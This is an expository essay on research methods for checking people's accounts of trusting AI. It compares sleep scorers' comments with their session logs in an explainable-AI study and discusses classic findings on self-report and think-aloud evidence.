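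Researchers can partly check what people say against a record of what they did. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) did this in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* with eight professionals who mark arousals in sleep recordings. Arousals are brief disruptions of sleep that doctors count to help diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea.

The AI suggested where arousals began. In two of the four conditions, it also showed its confidence and the signals that had most influenced its suggestions. Participants either had the AI's help from the start or scored a recording alone and then revised their work with the AI. A moderator watched through screen sharing. The comments came mainly from written answers to open questions, so there were no planned follow-up questions as there would be in an interview.

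On a scale from 1 to 10, participants rated their trust in the explained AI at 8.8 on average, their trust in the unexplained AI at 7.3, and their confidence in their own manual scoring at 8.4. Kraft and colleagues conclude that participants trusted the explained AI slightly more than themselves, but among eight people a difference of 0.4 is only about three rating points in total. The gap between the explained and unexplained AI is larger, but everyone scored the same patient's recording in a given condition, so the AI's performance on those recordings may have contributed to it.

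The comments varied more than one would expect from the averages. One participant said the explanations served as confirmation, and another said they helped but weren't decisive. A third looked at why the AI had marked an event and then decided who was right. At the other extreme, one participant wrote "95% correctly marked".

The moderator had seen how that last participant worked. In a session with the unexplained AI, the participant looked only at the places the AI had marked, accepted nearly all its suggestions and skipped the rest of the recording. The session took five minutes, compared with a median of 18 for that condition. (The paper doesn't say whose session was the five-minute one, but only one person worked this way.)

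The participant also did badly in another part of the study, in which everyone scored two recordings alone before seeing the AI's suggestions. Measured against the scorers' consensus, this participant's results were the worst of the eight both before and after seeing the suggestions. Kraft and colleagues say that the results and the comment together strongly indicate misplaced trust.

The logs clearly show the deference, but it is harder to tell whether the trust was misplaced, because sleep scorers often disagree. Average pairwise agreement between them (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.12, compared with 0.47 for the doctors who reviewed pneumonia cases. The researchers therefore used two answer keys. One was a consensus calculated from everyone's unaided marks and the clinic's original scoring. The other was the clinic's scoring alone, which followed the same standard as the AI's training data.

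The table compares the AI and this participant with both keys.

| | Scorers' consensus | Clinic's scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Arousals in the answer key | 76 | 160 |
| Share of the arousals that the AI found | 96% | 81% |
| Share of the AI's 210 marks that were right | 35% | 62% |
| Participant's right marks, alone (out of 212) | 56 | 82 |
| Participant's right marks, after seeing the AI's (out of 311) | 75 | 133 |
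| Increase in right marks (out of 99 more marks) | 19 | 51 |

If "95% correctly marked" meant that 95% of the AI's marks were right, the figure was far too high by either key. If it meant that the AI had found 95% of the arousals, the figure was almost exactly right by the consensus. The paper also reports a spoken remark, apparently from the same person, that the AI marked 95% of the arousals correctly, which fits the second meaning better. An interviewer could have settled this by asking, "Do you mean that it rarely misses an arousal, or that its marks are rarely wrong?"

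The participant's results also depend on which scoring is used as the answer key. About four in five of the extra marks were wrong by the consensus, but about half were right by the clinic's scoring, under which the participant's overall performance with the AI equalled the group average. In the session where the participant skipped everything the AI hadn't marked, their total number of arousals was closer to the clinic's than anyone else's was. Relying so heavily on the AI worked well there, although the participant couldn't know how many arousals the AI had missed.

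Explanations were not the immediate cause either, because the AI gave none in that session. The session was the participant's last, so trust built up in earlier sessions, perhaps with the help of explanations, may have carried over.

Comparing comments with logs can also show that a statement is true only in some conditions. Another participant wrote that scoring went much faster with the AI that gave explanations because they could rely on it to mark everything important. This person was 1.5 times as fast with explanations as without when the AI helped from the start, but took about twice as long with explanations when using the AI to revise their own scoring.

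### Why people's accounts can be wrong

People may sincerely give a reason that had no effect on them. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often can't observe what caused their own behaviour, so they offer a cause that seems plausible.

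Something similar may happen with AI. Kraft and colleagues cite an experiment by Prinster and colleagues in which the type of explanation affected how much radiologists trusted and relied on an AI, mostly without their noticing. They also cite Gaube and colleagues, who found that clinicians may express scepticism about an AI's advice and follow it anyway. A radiologist could therefore be wrong about whether the red patch influenced her.

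Relying on memory makes this worse. The sleep scorers answered the final questionnaire at the end of a study that took about five and a half hours, and by then they may have confused one session with another. The bird app's users had to recall identifications they had made in daily life.

People may also want to please the researcher. Kim and colleagues told their participants that they had no connection with the app's developers, which should have made criticism easier. The sleep scorers, by contrast, assessed the research team's own tool while a moderator watched. Many other experts had refused to take part, mostly because they feared losing their jobs to AI or giving away their expertise, so those who agreed were probably more favourable to AI than their colleagues.

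The sleep study also required participants to engage with the explanations. All eight said the explanations were completely understandable and helped them check the AI's suggestions. Their answers don't show that they would read explanations on an ordinary working day.

Small samples are better suited to discovering that a behaviour exists than to estimating how common it is. If 10% of users never read explanations, a random group of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one of them, and a group of eight has a 57% chance. But when three people out of 20 say they can't judge an app's accuracy, the share among all users could be from about 3% to 38%, even if the 20 were a random sample. Kim and colleagues deliberately chose a varied group, so the share is even less certain.

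### Accounts given during the task

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), a reply to Nisbett and Wilson, Ericsson and Simon argued that people can report accurately what they are attending to while they do a task. Reports become unreliable when researchers ask later, or ask for general reasons, because people then have to reconstruct or guess what happened. By this account, "I'm looking at the edge of this mass" is better evidence than "I usually look at the edges."

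In the think-aloud study that preceded the experiment with Theta, one participant caught ChatGPT's mistake about the Go board. The researchers did not have to rely on anyone's memory to know which source had exposed it.

Ericsson and Simon are persuasive about what people notice and check, but less so about what causes their decisions. The shoppers probably weren't thinking about the position of the stockings, so thinking aloud wouldn't have revealed its effect. A radiologist may not notice that an AI's confident tone has swayed her. To find out whether it did, researchers would have to vary the tone at random and compare decisions.

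Thinking aloud can also change how people work, especially if the researcher asks them to justify each step. Having to give reasons might make them check an AI's advice more carefully, as Buçinca and colleagues' designs did. An experimenter could measure this by asking only half the participants to think aloud.

Thinking aloud is also impractical in front of a patient. As a compromise, a researcher can replay a recording of the screen soon after the session and ask about particular decisions. A researcher could have shown the sleep scorer ten suggestions the scorer had accepted within seconds and a few places the scorer had skipped, and asked what they remembered noticing at each. The scorer would still rely on memory but would have specific cases to recall.

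### Relevant reasons without right answers

Interviews can show whether people trust or doubt an AI for relevant reasons, even when nobody knows the right answer. For example, sleep scorers follow guidelines that count arousals only during sleep. One scorer was surprised that the AI had marked arousals while the patient was awake. If the patient really was awake, that was a good reason to doubt those marks.

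Some of the scorers' other observations are harder to interpret. One said that the AI used very different data from what a human scorer normally looks at. According to the explanations, it relied most on breathing and pulse, whereas the guidelines require an arousal to be visible in the brain's electrical activity. This seems a relevant reason for caution, but the researchers acknowledge that their method may have distorted the explanations for some signals. The scorer may therefore have correctly described explanations that misrepresented the AI.

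The bird app's users also had a good reason to doubt the app when it named rare birds. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 birds belong to a common species and 10 belong to a similar but rare one. An app that identifies each species correctly 90% of the time will name the rare species correctly 9 times and incorrectly 99 times. It will therefore be right only about 8% of the time when it names the rare species, although it is right 90% of the time overall.

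The interviews show that rarity is a relevant reason to doubt the app, but not how much users should doubt it, or how often users who doubted it for that reason were right. Merlin can take the location and season into account, so it may already have allowed for a bird's rarity. A user who also makes a large allowance for rarity could reject correct identifications.

People can also trust an AI the right amount for a poor reason. Someone who trusts Merlin because it is popular may have a realistic idea of its accuracy, but they would probably trust it just as much if an update made it worse. An interviewer can explore this by asking what would make the person trust the app less and whether they would notice if that happened. The participant who thought the app was perfect had said they might not notice mistakes. Miller's standard is that trust should depend on how trustworthy the system is.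 This person's trust would probably not meet that standard, however accurate the app was.

The same approach works for questions with no right answer. An interviewer could ask the nurse who was thinking of moving into software whether she had checked the salary figures, talked to anyone who had made the same move, or considered a different nursing job. Her answers would show whether she had good reasons for following the chatbot's advice, but not whether she would be happier in software.
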